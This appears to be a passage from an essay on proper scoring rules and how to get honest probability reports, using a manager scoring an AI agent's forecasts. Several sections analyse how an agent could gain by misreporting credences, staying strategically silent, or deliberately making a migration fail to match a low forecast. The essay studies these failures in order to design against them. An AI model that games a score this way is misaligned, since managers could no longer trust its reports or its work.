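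In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these two aspects of a forecaster's record. Sort the claims into groups that received the same credence, and find the fraction of each group that proved true. The average Brier loss then equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where:

- miscalibration is the average squared gap between the credence given to a group and the fraction of the group that proved true;
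- discrimination is the average squared gap between that fraction and the fraction of all claims that proved true (the base rate);
- uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, which is the same for everyone who forecasts the same claims.

Both averages weight each group by its size. Meteorologists often call discrimination "resolution", a use of the word unrelated to resolving a claim. Waghmare and Ziegel give a similar split for proper scoring rules in general.

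Suppose a company runs 100 software jobs in a year and 60 finish on time. Fifty of the jobs are routine, and 45 of those finish on time. The other 50 are difficult, and 15 of those do. Four agents forecast whether each job will finish on time. The uncertainty is 0.24 for each agent.

| Agent | Credence for routine / difficult jobs | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier loss | Average log score |
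|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | −0.67 |
| Honest | 0.90 / 0.30 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.150 | −0.47 |
| Hedging | 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.190 | −0.57 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 / 0.10 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 0.174 | −0.62 |

The base-rate agent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the manager decide which jobs need a backup plan. The hedging and overconfident agents are badly calibrated, yet they are more useful because they give routine and difficult jobs different numbers. A manager who noticed that the hedging agent's 0.7 came true 90 per cent of the time could read it as 0.9. No such correction would make the base-rate agent's forecasts distinguish routine jobs from difficult ones. Gneiting and Raftery likewise note that weather forecasts based on historical averages are calibrated by construction but often too vague. They argue that forecasters should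 make their predictions as sharp (concentrated on particular outcomes) as they can while remaining calibrated.

Murphy's split needs a fair amount of data. In a group of three or four claims, the fraction that prove true will often be far from the credence by chance alone, which inflates both the measured miscalibration and the measured discrimination.

Since uncertainty depends on the claims, a manager can't fairly compare the raw scores of two agents that forecast different claims. A common adjustment is the skill score, which divides an agent's improvement over a reference forecast, often the base rate, by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper.

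Suppose the reference forecast for a single claim is 0.6. It loses 0.16 if the claim is true and 0.36 if it is false, so dividing the agent's loss by the reference's gives the same error more weight when the claim is true. An agent that believes 0.7 then gets its best expected skill score by reporting 0.84. Murphy showed that the benefit of such distortions becomes negligible over many independent forecasts, but it could matter in a short dialogue. The manager can avoid the problem by subtracting the reference's loss instead of dividing by it. The agent's report doesn't affect the amount subtracted, so its best report is still 0.7.

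### Choosing between proper rules

The honest credence is the best report under every strictly proper rule, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize other reports. In the table above, the overconfident agent does better than the hedging agent on the Brier score and worse on the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently no matter how many forecasts those forecasters make, and conclude that the choice of rule should depend on what the forecasts are for.

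In 1989, Mark Schervish described a proper score for a yes-or-no claim as, in effect, a weighted total of the losses from many simple decisions, each of which depends on whether the credence is above some threshold. One manager might arrange a backup plan if the chance of success is below 0.95, and another only if it is below 0.5. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, while the log score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

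This makes the log score better suited to rare disasters. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the migration will destroy customer records, but reports 1 in 10,000. Under the Brier score, the misreport raises its expected loss by about 0.0001, some 400 times less than if it had reported 0.5 when it believed 0.7. Under the log score, the misreport raises its expected loss by 0.036, nearly half as much as reporting 0.5 instead of 0.7 would.

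The drawback of the log score is that it has no lower limit. An agent that gives 0.999 to a claim that proves false scores −6.9, which can outweigh dozens of good forecasts. An agent that reports 1 for a false claim scores minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset. A clerical mistake in recording the outcome would do the same damage. The largest possible Brier loss is 1, so the manager knows in advance the most an agent can lose on any one claim. One compromise is to use the log score but accept only credences between 0.01 and 0.99. An agent that believes 0.999 then does best to report 0.99, and an agent whose credence is within the limits still does best to report it honestly. Both rules are widely used. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

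Every strictly proper rule encourages a speaker to look for evidence before answering, because the honest curve is bowl-shaped, but some rules do so more strongly than others. An agent with a credence of 0.5 expects a Brier loss of 0.25. Running a test that will move its credence to either 0.7 or 0.3 lowers that expected loss to 0.21. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) states the general result that, among forecasters with the same initial beliefs, the one with more information expects the better score.

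The incentive to gather more evidence shrinks as evidence accumulates. Suppose an agent wants to forecast whether the next run of a migration will succeed, and it can make trial runs first. It knows nothing about the success rate, so it considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. With no trials, its expected Brier loss is 0.250. The first trial reduces this to 0.222 and the second to 0.208, but the tenth reduces it by only about 0.001. If each trial carries a penalty equivalent to 0.005 of Brier loss, and the agent has to fix the number of trials in advance, it will run four.

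In a chapter based on joint work, Neyman compares rules using the same set-up, with flips of a biased coin. The expert pays for each flip and can stop at any time. For a fair comparison, Neyman scales the rules so that an expert who knows the coin's bias exactly expects a score of 1 and one who never flips it gets 0. The results are exact only as the cost of a flip approaches zero, but simulations with higher costs gave similar results.

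Of the three most familiar rules, the log score gives the smallest average error in the expert's final estimate. The error is about 7 per cent larger under the Brier score and 14 per cent larger under the spherical score, another bounded rule. If the manager cares mainly about avoiding very large errors, the Brier score does better than the log score, and for the most extreme versions of this preference the spherical score does better than both. The log score encourages experts to work hard on telling 98 per cent from 99, while the flatter rules encourage them to spend more effort on coins that are closer to fair.

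These differences are modest compared with the effect of raising the stakes. Neyman finds that the average error scales with the fourth root of the cost of a flip. Doubling the payment per point affects the expert's decisions in the same way as halving that cost, so it would reduce the error by about 16 per cent, more than switching from the Brier score to the log score would.

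## When does a speaker still gain by misstating a credence?

Under a proper scoring rule, a speaker does best by reporting their true credence if they care only about their expected score, cannot affect the outcome and speak once. Many speakers don't meet these conditions. An agent may want the manager to approve its plan, or it may want to beat a rival. Interests like these can give a speaker more to gain from misstating a credence than from reporting it honestly, and the remedies all have drawbacks.

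### An interest in being believed

Suppose the agent benefits when the manager expects the migration to succeed, perhaps because the manager then gives it more work. Let λ be the value to the agent of each unit of reported credence, measured in the same units as the Brier loss. Raising the report by 0.1 is then worth 0.1λ. Since the agent's expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², it wants to maximise:

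λq − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The slope of this expression as q changes is λ − 2(q − p), which is zero when q = p + λ/2. An agent with a credence of 0.7 and a λ of 0.2 therefore reports 0.8. Exaggerating brings it a benefit of 0.02 and lowers its expected score by 0.01.

Any positive λ shifts the report away from the speaker's credence. The benefit of a misreport grows in proportion to its size, but the Brier penalty grows with the square of its size, so the benefit exceeds the penalty when the misreport is small enough.

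The manager can reduce the shift from 0.1 to 0.01 by multiplying every score by ten, but if the score determines a payment, the payments also become ten times larger. A manager who knows λ could instead subtract λ/2 from every report. This works for most credences, but an agent can't report more than 1, so in this example every credence from 0.9 upwards produces a report of 1. The log score avoids that problem, because an agent that is less than certain will never risk an infinite penalty by reporting 1. To correct the reports under either rule, the manager has to know how much the agent gains from being believed.

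### An interest in the decision

Sometimes a speaker cares more about what the listener does than what the listener believes. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster how likely it is to rain on the day of a ceremony. The mayor will rent a banquet hall from the forecaster's relative if the probability is above some threshold. The forecaster gains from exaggerating only if the exaggeration raises the forecast above the threshold.

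The migration could present the same temptation. Suppose the manager will hire a backup team unless the agent reports a credence of at least 0.8, and the agent would accept up to 0.04 of extra expected Brier loss to avoid that. An agent that believes 0.7 will report 0.8, because doing so adds only 0.01 to its expected loss. Every agent with a credence between 0.6 and 0.8 will likewise report exactly 0.8. Below 0.6 the exaggeration adds more than 0.04, and above 0.8 the agent doesn't need to exaggerate. A manager who sees many reports right at the threshold should be suspicious.

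Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which gives the expert an ordinary proper score minus the chosen decision's value to them. Here the manager would promise to deduct 0.04 from the agent's score if no backup team is hired. The deduction cancels the agent's gain from the decision, so only the proper score influences its report. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form. The manager doesn't have to disclose the threshold, since the agent only needs to know that the deduction will match the decision. Keeping the threshold secret without making the deduction is less effective, because an agent that can roughly guess the threshold will still exaggerate.

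The deduction may leave experts worse off than if they had said nothing, so they may refuse to take part. An expert might expect the manager to make the expert's favorite decision if there is no forecast. To guarantee that experts take part whatever they expect, the manager has to leave them at least as well off as under their favorite decision. This can cost as much as the largest difference between what two decisions are worth to the expert. Boutilier therefore advises decision makers to consult experts who share their interests or have little stake in the decision, or employees whom they can require to give a forecast.

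The manager also has to know what each decision is worth to the agent. Boutilier shows that if the manager can place each of these values within a range of width δ, the agent can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. This limit falls to δ if the manager always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. Under the Brier score, an agent that could gain δ from a different decision can benefit from misstating its credence by up to √δ, so a δ of 0.01 allows a misreport of up to 0.1. But the agent has reason to misreport only when its credence is close to the threshold, where the manager's options are almost equally good and a wrong decision does little harm.

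### Prizes for the best score

A manager might promise the next project to whichever of two agents scores better. The agents then care about their rank instead of their expected score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, show how this changes the best report. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and her rival reports 0.9. If she reports 0.8, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she considers 20 per cent likely. Reporting 0.95 lowers her expected score, but she then wins if the event happens, which she considers 80 per cent likely.

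In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the other entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best choice if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. With a fixed number of forecasters and events, the prize can be awarded in only finitely many ways, but a forecaster can report infinitely many credences, so some false reports must give exactly the same chance of winning as the honest one.

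Their solution is to choose the winner by a weighted lottery. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance, which rises or falls with their performance:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The score has to lie between 0 and 1, for example one minus the Brier loss. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. Under a proper rule, she does that by reporting her true credence. Dividing each score by the total would also give valid chances, but the total varies with the outcome, which would distort the incentive.

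In the example, the forecaster who honestly reports 0.8 against a rival's 0.9 has a 48.5 per cent chance of the prize if the event happens and a 58.5 per cent chance if it does not. Weighted by her beliefs, her overall chance is 50.5 per cent. Reporting 0.95 would reduce it to 49.4 per cent.

These figures also show that the lottery is barely better than a coin toss at finding the better forecaster. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of a hundred wins at most 2 per cent of the time. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose running a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows. But if forecasters don't believe the events are independent, honesty may no longer be their best choice.

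The lotteries can require a very large number of claims. Suppose one agent honestly reports 0.7 for every claim and its rival always reports 0.5. If the manager compares total scores, the honest agent needs about 60 claims to have a 95 per cent chance of winning. With the lotteries, it wins each claim with a probability of only 0.52, so it needs about 1,700. The log score can't be used in the lotteries because it has no lower limit.

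Exaggeration may not matter to an organiser who only wants to average many forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis by Lichtendahl and others in which, under one model of what forecasters know, a simple average of strategic forecasts was more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They reply that better ways to combine forecasts can make use of honest reports. In any case, a manager who has to plan around one agent's credence can't rely on other agents' exaggerations to balance it. It would be simpler to drop the prize and reward each agent for its own score.

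### Dislike of risk

A speaker who dislikes risk can also gain by reporting a less extreme probability than they believe, even though this lowers their expected score. Suppose a company pays a contractor $100 multiplied by one minus the Brier loss. A contractor who believes 0.8 and says so receives $96 if the claim is true and $36 if it is false, an average of $84. Reporting 0.7 would bring $91 or $51, an average of $83. Many people would give up a dollar on average to receive $15 more if the claim is false. If the contractor's satisfaction rises with the square root of the payment, the best report is about 0.74.

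Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, remove the incentive to play safe by paying with a chance of a prize instead of a sum of money. Once the outcome is known, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the speaker wins a fixed prize if their Brier loss is below it. A loss of 0.04 gives a 96 per cent chance of winning. The speaker either wins the prize or doesn't, so there is no middle amount to play safe for. An honest report maximises the overall probability of winning, which is one minus the expected Brier loss, so anyone who prefers winning should report honestly.

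Hossain and Okui tested the method on 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students saw how many of the 100 balls in an urn were each colour and gave the probability of drawing a particular colour, once for a lottery prize and once for a payment based directly on the Brier score. Their reports were closer to the true probability with the lottery. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout also found that payment by lottery made people report probabilities as if they were indifferent to risk. But Hossain and Okui cite an earlier experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which people behaved less as if they were indifferent to risk when paid by lottery than when paid in money.

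In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them for that probability. To answer honestly, they only had to repeat the number. Under the lottery method, their answer determined their chance of winning $8. The experimenters told all the students that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, but showed only some of them the chance of winning for each possible answer.

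Students who saw the chances gave a false answer 41.5 per cent of the time, against 21.7 per cent for those who did not. When the true probability was not 0.5, the figures were 52.8 and 20.3 per cent. False answers from the students who saw the chances tended to lie between the true probability and 0.5. Another group started without the details but learned after each round what chance their answers had earned. Their rate of false answers rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

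People probably misreport because a small change seems to gain more than it loses. With a true probability of 0.8, changing the answer from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the chance of winning from 36 to 51 per cent if the urn is blue, and lowers it only from 96 to 91 per cent if the urn is red. Because red is four times as likely, the change reduces the overall chance by one percentage point, which is worth eight cents. One student explained that answering 50 per cent gave a 75 per cent chance of the prize whichever urn came up. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false answers to 32.5 per cent, though the reduction could be due to chance. When the researchers offered another group the same pairs of chances without asking for a belief, most still didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance.

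In a *Replication Report*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. This supports the analysis but is not a second experiment. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, which summarises work by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports that complex incentives do not always produce better data online than simply asking people what they think.

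The mathematics still holds for people who maximise their chance of winning. But these results suggest that a manager should tell human speakers plainly that honesty gives them the best chance, and give the formula to anyone who wants it. Only one of the 60 students who did not see the details asked for them. The drawback is that speakers who don't see the formula have to trust the manager that honesty is their best strategy.

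The lottery also fails if the speaker has a private stake in the event. A cautious contractor who will earn a large bonus if the migration succeeds might understate the probability of success to have a better chance of the prize if the bonus is lost, much as people buy insurance. Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can elicit an honest probability from someone with a stake in the event unless its designer fully knows how that person values money.

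### Forecasts that change the outcome

If the agent says the migration will probably succeed, the staff may prepare more carefully for the deadline, which makes success more likely. Let f be the probability of success once everyone has heard the agent's report of q. The expected Brier loss is now:

f(1 − f) + (q − f)²

If the probability of the outcome, f, depends on the report, the agent can influence the part of its expected loss that comes from uncertainty, which it can't do when f is fixed. It can therefore lower its expected loss by making the outcome more predictable, even if its report becomes less accurate.

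Suppose the migration has a 0.7 chance of success if the agent reports 0.7, and each 0.1 added to the report raises that chance by 0.025. Reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.210. Reporting 0.8 raises the true chance to 0.725 and lowers the expected loss to 0.205, the lowest possible, so the agent reports 0.8 while believing 0.725. If each 0.1 raised the chance by 0.05, the agent would do best to report that success is certain, although the true chance would be only 0.85. A lower report can also raise the chance of success, for instance by bringing in extra help, and the agent then does best to understate that chance.

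Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that a speaker can usually gain by misstating a credence when people's reactions to the prediction affect the outcome. They call a prediction a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. They prove that, for every strictly proper rule, some situations have exactly one fixed point but another report has a better expected score. They also prove that if the way people react is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth possibilities, the best report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

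The error is limited when the report has little influence on the event. If adding 0.1 to the report moves the true chance by at most 0.025, the best report under the Brier score is never more than 0.125 from the true chance. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps.

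For claims with two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the manager likes, but its penalties must vary enormously across the probability scale. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a human expert who would have to be paid millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, such as finishing on time, finishing late and never finishing, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

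Accuracy may not be enough either. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would prove accurate once readers had reacted to it. The special rule for two outcomes would lead the AI to choose either 10 or 90 per cent, depending on the formula, and its choice would help decide whether the bank failed.

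Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also consider training methods that don't reward the AI for its influence. One method takes people's reaction to the last prediction as given, finds the best prediction, and repeats the process with the new reaction. Under suitable conditions this converges to a fixed point, though which one depends on the starting prediction. The manager could also seal the agent's credence until after the deadline so that nobody can react to it, but then the manager couldn't use it for planning.

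Sealing the credence doesn't help if the agent runs the migration. An agent that has reported 0.3 loses 0.49 if the migration succeeds and only 0.09 if it fails, so its score gives it a reason to let the work fail. It could even report 0 and then make the migration fail, for a loss of 0. The manager could ask an agent with no control over the work to make the forecast. Or the manager could give the agent running the migration a reward for success greater than 1, the largest possible Brier loss, so that it always does better if the migration succeeds. The reward doesn't depend on the number reported, so an agent that is indifferent to risk still has no reason to misstate its credence.

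### Speaking twice

In a dialogue, what one speaker says can change what the next one knows. Whether this discourages honesty depends on how the manager divides the credit. Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, which many prediction markets use, gives each speaker the score of their own forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced, so repeating the previous forecast earns nothing.

Under this rule, a speaker who expects another turn may prefer to keep quiet. In *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, Ban (2018) describes an expert who receives private clues about a quantity on Sunday and Tuesday, while the public receives a clue on Monday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount. A single clue doesn't reveal the quantity, but the average of a high clue and a low one equals it exactly.

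If the expert shares his clue on Sunday, there is a 50 per cent chance that Monday's clue will differ from it. If it does, the public will know the answer and he will have nothing to add. He can announce that the clues are not all the same only if the first two match and his second differs, which has a 25 per cent chance. If he says nothing until Tuesday, he will have all three clues, with a 75 per cent chance that they are not all the same. Silence is therefore better under the log score, or any other rule that rewards an exact answer highly enough. In other cases a speaker might do better to lie, since a false forecast can mislead the next speaker and leave a larger error to correct for credit later.

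Ban draws on work by Chen and others on how the best time to speak depends on the way the speakers' information combines. If each person's information is worth less once the other's is known, both do best to speak honestly and early. If the two pieces are worth more together, as with the clues, both do best to wait. In mixed cases, a speaker can gain by lying. Ban finds that when the speakers' clues follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the log score rewards prompt honesty if the clues are not too strongly correlated, but the Brier score never does for speakers who forecast repeatedly.

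Ban proposes three repairs:

- **Give everyone the score of the final forecast.** Nobody then gains by misleading the others, but speakers have no reason to be prompt, and people who contribute nothing get the same score as everyone else.
- **Give each speaker the lowest of their scores.** A second forecast can then only hurt, so each person speaks once and honestly. But they may wait for the best moment, and they won't share anything they learn afterwards.
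- **Give less credit for later forecasts.** If the credit falls steeply enough with time, speakers do best to reveal what they know at once and to update it as they learn more.

Ban prefers the falling credit and shows that, under mild conditions, it works unless the speakers' clues are perfectly correlated given the outcome, as in the expert example. But if the credit falls steeply, evidence found shortly before the deadline earns little, even if it is the most useful.

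Strategic silence is less of a risk when a manager scores each agent's standing credence every day without subtracting anyone else's score. An agent that shares its evidence then loses nothing when another agent learns from it, provided the two are not competing for a prize. The weakness is that the other agent can copy the credence and earn the same score from then on.

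## Does a single number say more than the speaker knows?

An agent with nothing to gain from misreporting may still feel that the manager is asking for too much precision, since its evidence might support "probably" without supporting 0.8 over 0.7. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes a version of this objection from Lowenthal's standard textbook on intelligence. Lowenthal asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", since an analyst who gives either figure is relying on gut feeling. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council defended its use of words on similar grounds, saying that numbers would "imply more rigor than we intend".

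A credence is supposed to record conviction, so the two figures do differ in meaning. But Lowenthal could be right that the difference is worthless. If claims given 0.7 come true no more often than claims given 0.6, the extra detail is noise, and rounding should do no harm. Rounding could even help if people who have to name a number tend to pick too extreme a number.

### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues tested this on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers estimated the percentage chance of events such as North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The analysis covers 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. Most of the forecasters were American men, their average age was 40, and more than half had postgraduate training.

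The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category and calculated how much this raised the Brier loss on each question. Two categories correspond to verbs such as "we assess", which imply only that a claim is more likely true than false. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to the official American table of probability words. "Superforecasters" are the top 2 per cent of each year's participants.

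| Forecasters | Average Brier loss | Increase with 7 categories | With 3 | With 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages look very large partly because their original losses were small. Someone who correctly gives an event a 2 per cent chance expects a Brier loss of about 0.02. Rounding that forecast to 25 per cent, the midpoint of the lower of two categories, adds about 0.05 to the expected loss, nearly quadrupling it.

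Writing "we assess" instead of a probability therefore discards a lot of information, especially from the best forecasters. The case against the seven-word table is much weaker. Friedman and colleagues stress that the table consistently reduced accuracy, but it raised the loss of 0.153 by only 0.7 per cent, or about 0.001. They also looked for the smallest number of equal categories into which forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed about 11, which is enough to separate 0.6 from 0.7. For a typical participant outside that group, their regression implies between three and four. This probably understates how many categories ordinary forecasters can use, because small losses are hard to detect without a lot of forecasts, but it gives Lowenthal's doubt some support.

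The concern that a single number says more than the speaker knows has more support near certainty. When the researchers rounded everyone's forecasts above 86 per cent to about 93, the loss on the median question fell slightly, and the log score improved by 7.5 per cent. The same happened at the bottom of the scale. Many people who said 99 per cent would have done better to say 93. Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real", although she thinks coarse categories do more harm in geopolitical forecasting.

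Forecasters' ability to use fine distinctions depended little on education, numeracy or thinking style. Those randomly assigned to an hour of probability training, or to a team, could use more categories than the rest. These results count against excusing the "poets" from giving numbers.

The study is a limited test of the objection. It did not randomly assign forecasters to use words or numbers, so it measures what is lost by rounding numerical forecasts, not how people would have forecast in words. The average forecast horizon was only 76 days, and the participants had volunteered for a numerical tournament. Mandel raises a similar problem with an intelligence prediction market, whose numerical format may attract analysts who are better at this kind of forecasting.

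Without prompting, the volunteers gave multiples of 5 per cent about three-quarters of the time. A manager could let the agent round to the nearest 5 per cent too, since this adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected Brier loss.

### Professionals who were too cautious

Intelligence analysts answer to managers and ministers, and they forecast whatever their reports need to cover. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied the 15 analysts on the Middle East and Africa team of a Canadian government assessment unit. From 2005 to 2011, the team attached numbers to its forecasts in internal drafts, using a nine-point scale (0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10 out of 10). Outside experts judged what had happened, and 1,514 forecasts had clear outcomes.

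The forced numbers scored much better than guesswork would have. Their average Brier loss was 0.074, against 0.240 for someone who gave every claim the base rate, and 94 per cent of them were on the right side of 0.5. Few fell between 0.4 and 0.6, where analysts who only wanted to play safe would have put them. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, meaning that they expressed less certainty than their knowledge justified. Events they rated at 7.5 out of 10 happened about nine times in ten, and they were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policy.

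The typical gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency was 12.7 percentage points. Using a fixed formula to make every forecast more extreme cut the gap to 4.2 points, but Mandel and Barnes chose the formula using the same forecasts and warn other organisations against copying it.

The score somewhat overstates the analysts' accuracy. They had left about 16 per cent of their forecasts without a number, because words such as "could" and "might" seemed too vague to translate, and about a fifth of the numbered forecasts had unclear outcomes. Counting the "could" and "might" forecasts as 0.5 raises the loss to 0.097, which is still good. Mandel and Barnes contrast their results with a study by Philip Tetlock, in which the best political experts' forecasts explained about 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, against 76 per cent here. In *Judging political judgment* (2014),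 Tetlock and Mellers worry that the two studies are not comparable. A nine-point scale also can't show whether the analysts could have told 0.75 from 0.8.

Evidence from other organisations is scarce. Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most do not track their own accuracy.

### When the evidence supports only a range

These studies show that people's numbers carry information, but they do not answer the philosophical objection that some evidence warrants no single number. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give the example of an urn with ten balls, where you saw three red balls go in and know nothing about the colours of the other seven. The chance of drawing red is at least 0.3, but nothing you know favours 0.4 over 0.9. The philosopher Jim Joyce argues that in such cases your credence should be as unspecific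 as your evidence, so here it would be the whole range from 0.3 to 1.

If that is right, the manager should ask for ranges and score them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane announced an obstacle to this in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011) and set it out in full in 2012. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the speaker's one best report is always the range they actually hold. No scoring rule for ranges can be strictly proper if its penalty is a single number that changes smoothly as the range changes.

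The reason takes three steps.

1. Every report has two possible penalties, one if the claim is true and one if it is false.
2. Suppose two different ranges have the same penalty if the claim is true. One of them must then do at least as well as the other if the claim is false. A speaker who holds the other range can report this one instead and be no worse off whatever happens, so honesty is not uniquely best. A strictly proper rule would therefore need a different penalty-if-true for every range.
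3. No smooth rule can manage that. Start with the range 0.2–0.4 and change it gradually into 0.6–0.8. One way is to slide both ends up together. Another is to raise the top end to 0.8 and then the bottom end to 0.6. The two routes have no range in common except at the start and finish. But each must pass through every penalty between the starting one and the final one, so a range on one route shares its penalty with a different range on the other. (If the starting and final penalties are equal, those two ranges are already such a pair.)

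One penalty cannot account for both ends of a range, because the ends can move separately. Single credences avoid this problem because there is only one direct route from, say, 0.3 to 0.7.

People disagree about which requirement to drop. Joyce would drop the single penalty. On one version of this idea, a range of credences receives a range of penalties, one for each number in it. Two agents' penalties may then overlap, so the manager often can't say which agent did better. Dropping smoothness is worse. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove that the penalty would have to jump almost everywhere, so the slightest change to a range could change the penalty sharply. Allowing infinite penalties does not help either.

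Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to let other ranges score as well as the one the speaker holds, as long as none scores better. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to learn the speaker's range. Given some modest further conditions, such as a better score for a range that lies wholly closer to the truth, every range must receive the same penalty as some single number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, then 0–1, 0.4–0.6 and 0.5 all receive the same score, and the speaker has no reason to report one rather than another. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this because they think the case for ranges rests on the quality of the evidence, not on accuracy.

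A manager who receives a range still has to turn it into a decision, perhaps by planning around the midpoint or the worst case. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* shows that speakers can be given a reason to report their ranges truthfully only if the decision-maker tells them this method. Asking for a range is therefore a real alternative to asking for a single number, but it requires a manager who knows the method in advance and is willing to disclose it.

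An agent that has only a range of probabilities must still choose a number if the manager insists on one. If it minimizes its worst-case expected Brier loss over that range, it will report 0.6 when the range is 0.6 to 0.9. With any range that includes 0.5, it will report 0.5, which loses 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who reasoned this way about the urn would answer 0.5. So the usual argument that retreating to 0.5 worsens the expected score does not apply to this agent, and the manager can't tell from the number whether the agent was ignorant or evasive.

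### The same 0.5 from different evidence

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler compare someone who has flipped a coin dozens of times and judged it fair with someone who has never seen it. Both might give heads a probability of 0.5, and they would then get the same score. Friedman and colleagues distinguish probability, the chance that a claim is true, from confidence, which is how sound a basis the speaker has for judging that chance.

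Two people can give the same probability but respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, their credence in heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 flips and someone who has seen no flips are therefore both at 0.5. If the next flip is heads, the first moves to 0.505 and the second to 0.67. Ten heads in a row would instead move them to about 0.54 and 0.92.

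An agent can report this difference without using a range. It might give the migration a credence of 0.5 today, 0.67 if next week's trial run succeeds and 0.33 if it fails. The manager can then see that the trial is worth waiting for, which would not have been clear if the agent had said "0.5, and I would stay near 0.5 either way". The agent is also committed to the extra figures. If the trial succeeds, the manager can score the 0.67 once the migration is over and ignore the 0.33. Today's credence must also equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each trial result is. An agent that said 0.5 today, 0.67 after a success and 0.6 after a failure would have contradicted itself, and the manager could use "Resolve" against it.

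This works only for evidence that somebody can name in advance. A credence that would barely move after one more trial run might still fall sharply on news that the database vendor had gone bankrupt. A defender of ranges will also object that the second person doesn't know enough to treat every bias as equally likely. That objection seems fair, and the extra figures don't answer it. But they do give the manager most of what a range was supposed to convey, in a form that a proper rule can score. The agent can also state a range, but the store should mark the single credence as the one to score. Otherwise an agent that reported "0.8, or anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9" could point to the lower end after a failure.

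### What else a hedge does

Replacing "probably" with a number can also remove meaning unrelated to probability. Bonnefon and Villejoubert showed this in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* (2005), in which 112 students at Leeds University Business School read eight statements containing either "possibly" or "probably". Four were neutral, such as a forecast of a snowstorm in Scotland, and four were criticisms or impositions, such as "You have probably made a big mistake". The students rated how well each probability from 10 to 100 per cent fitted what the speaker might have in mind.

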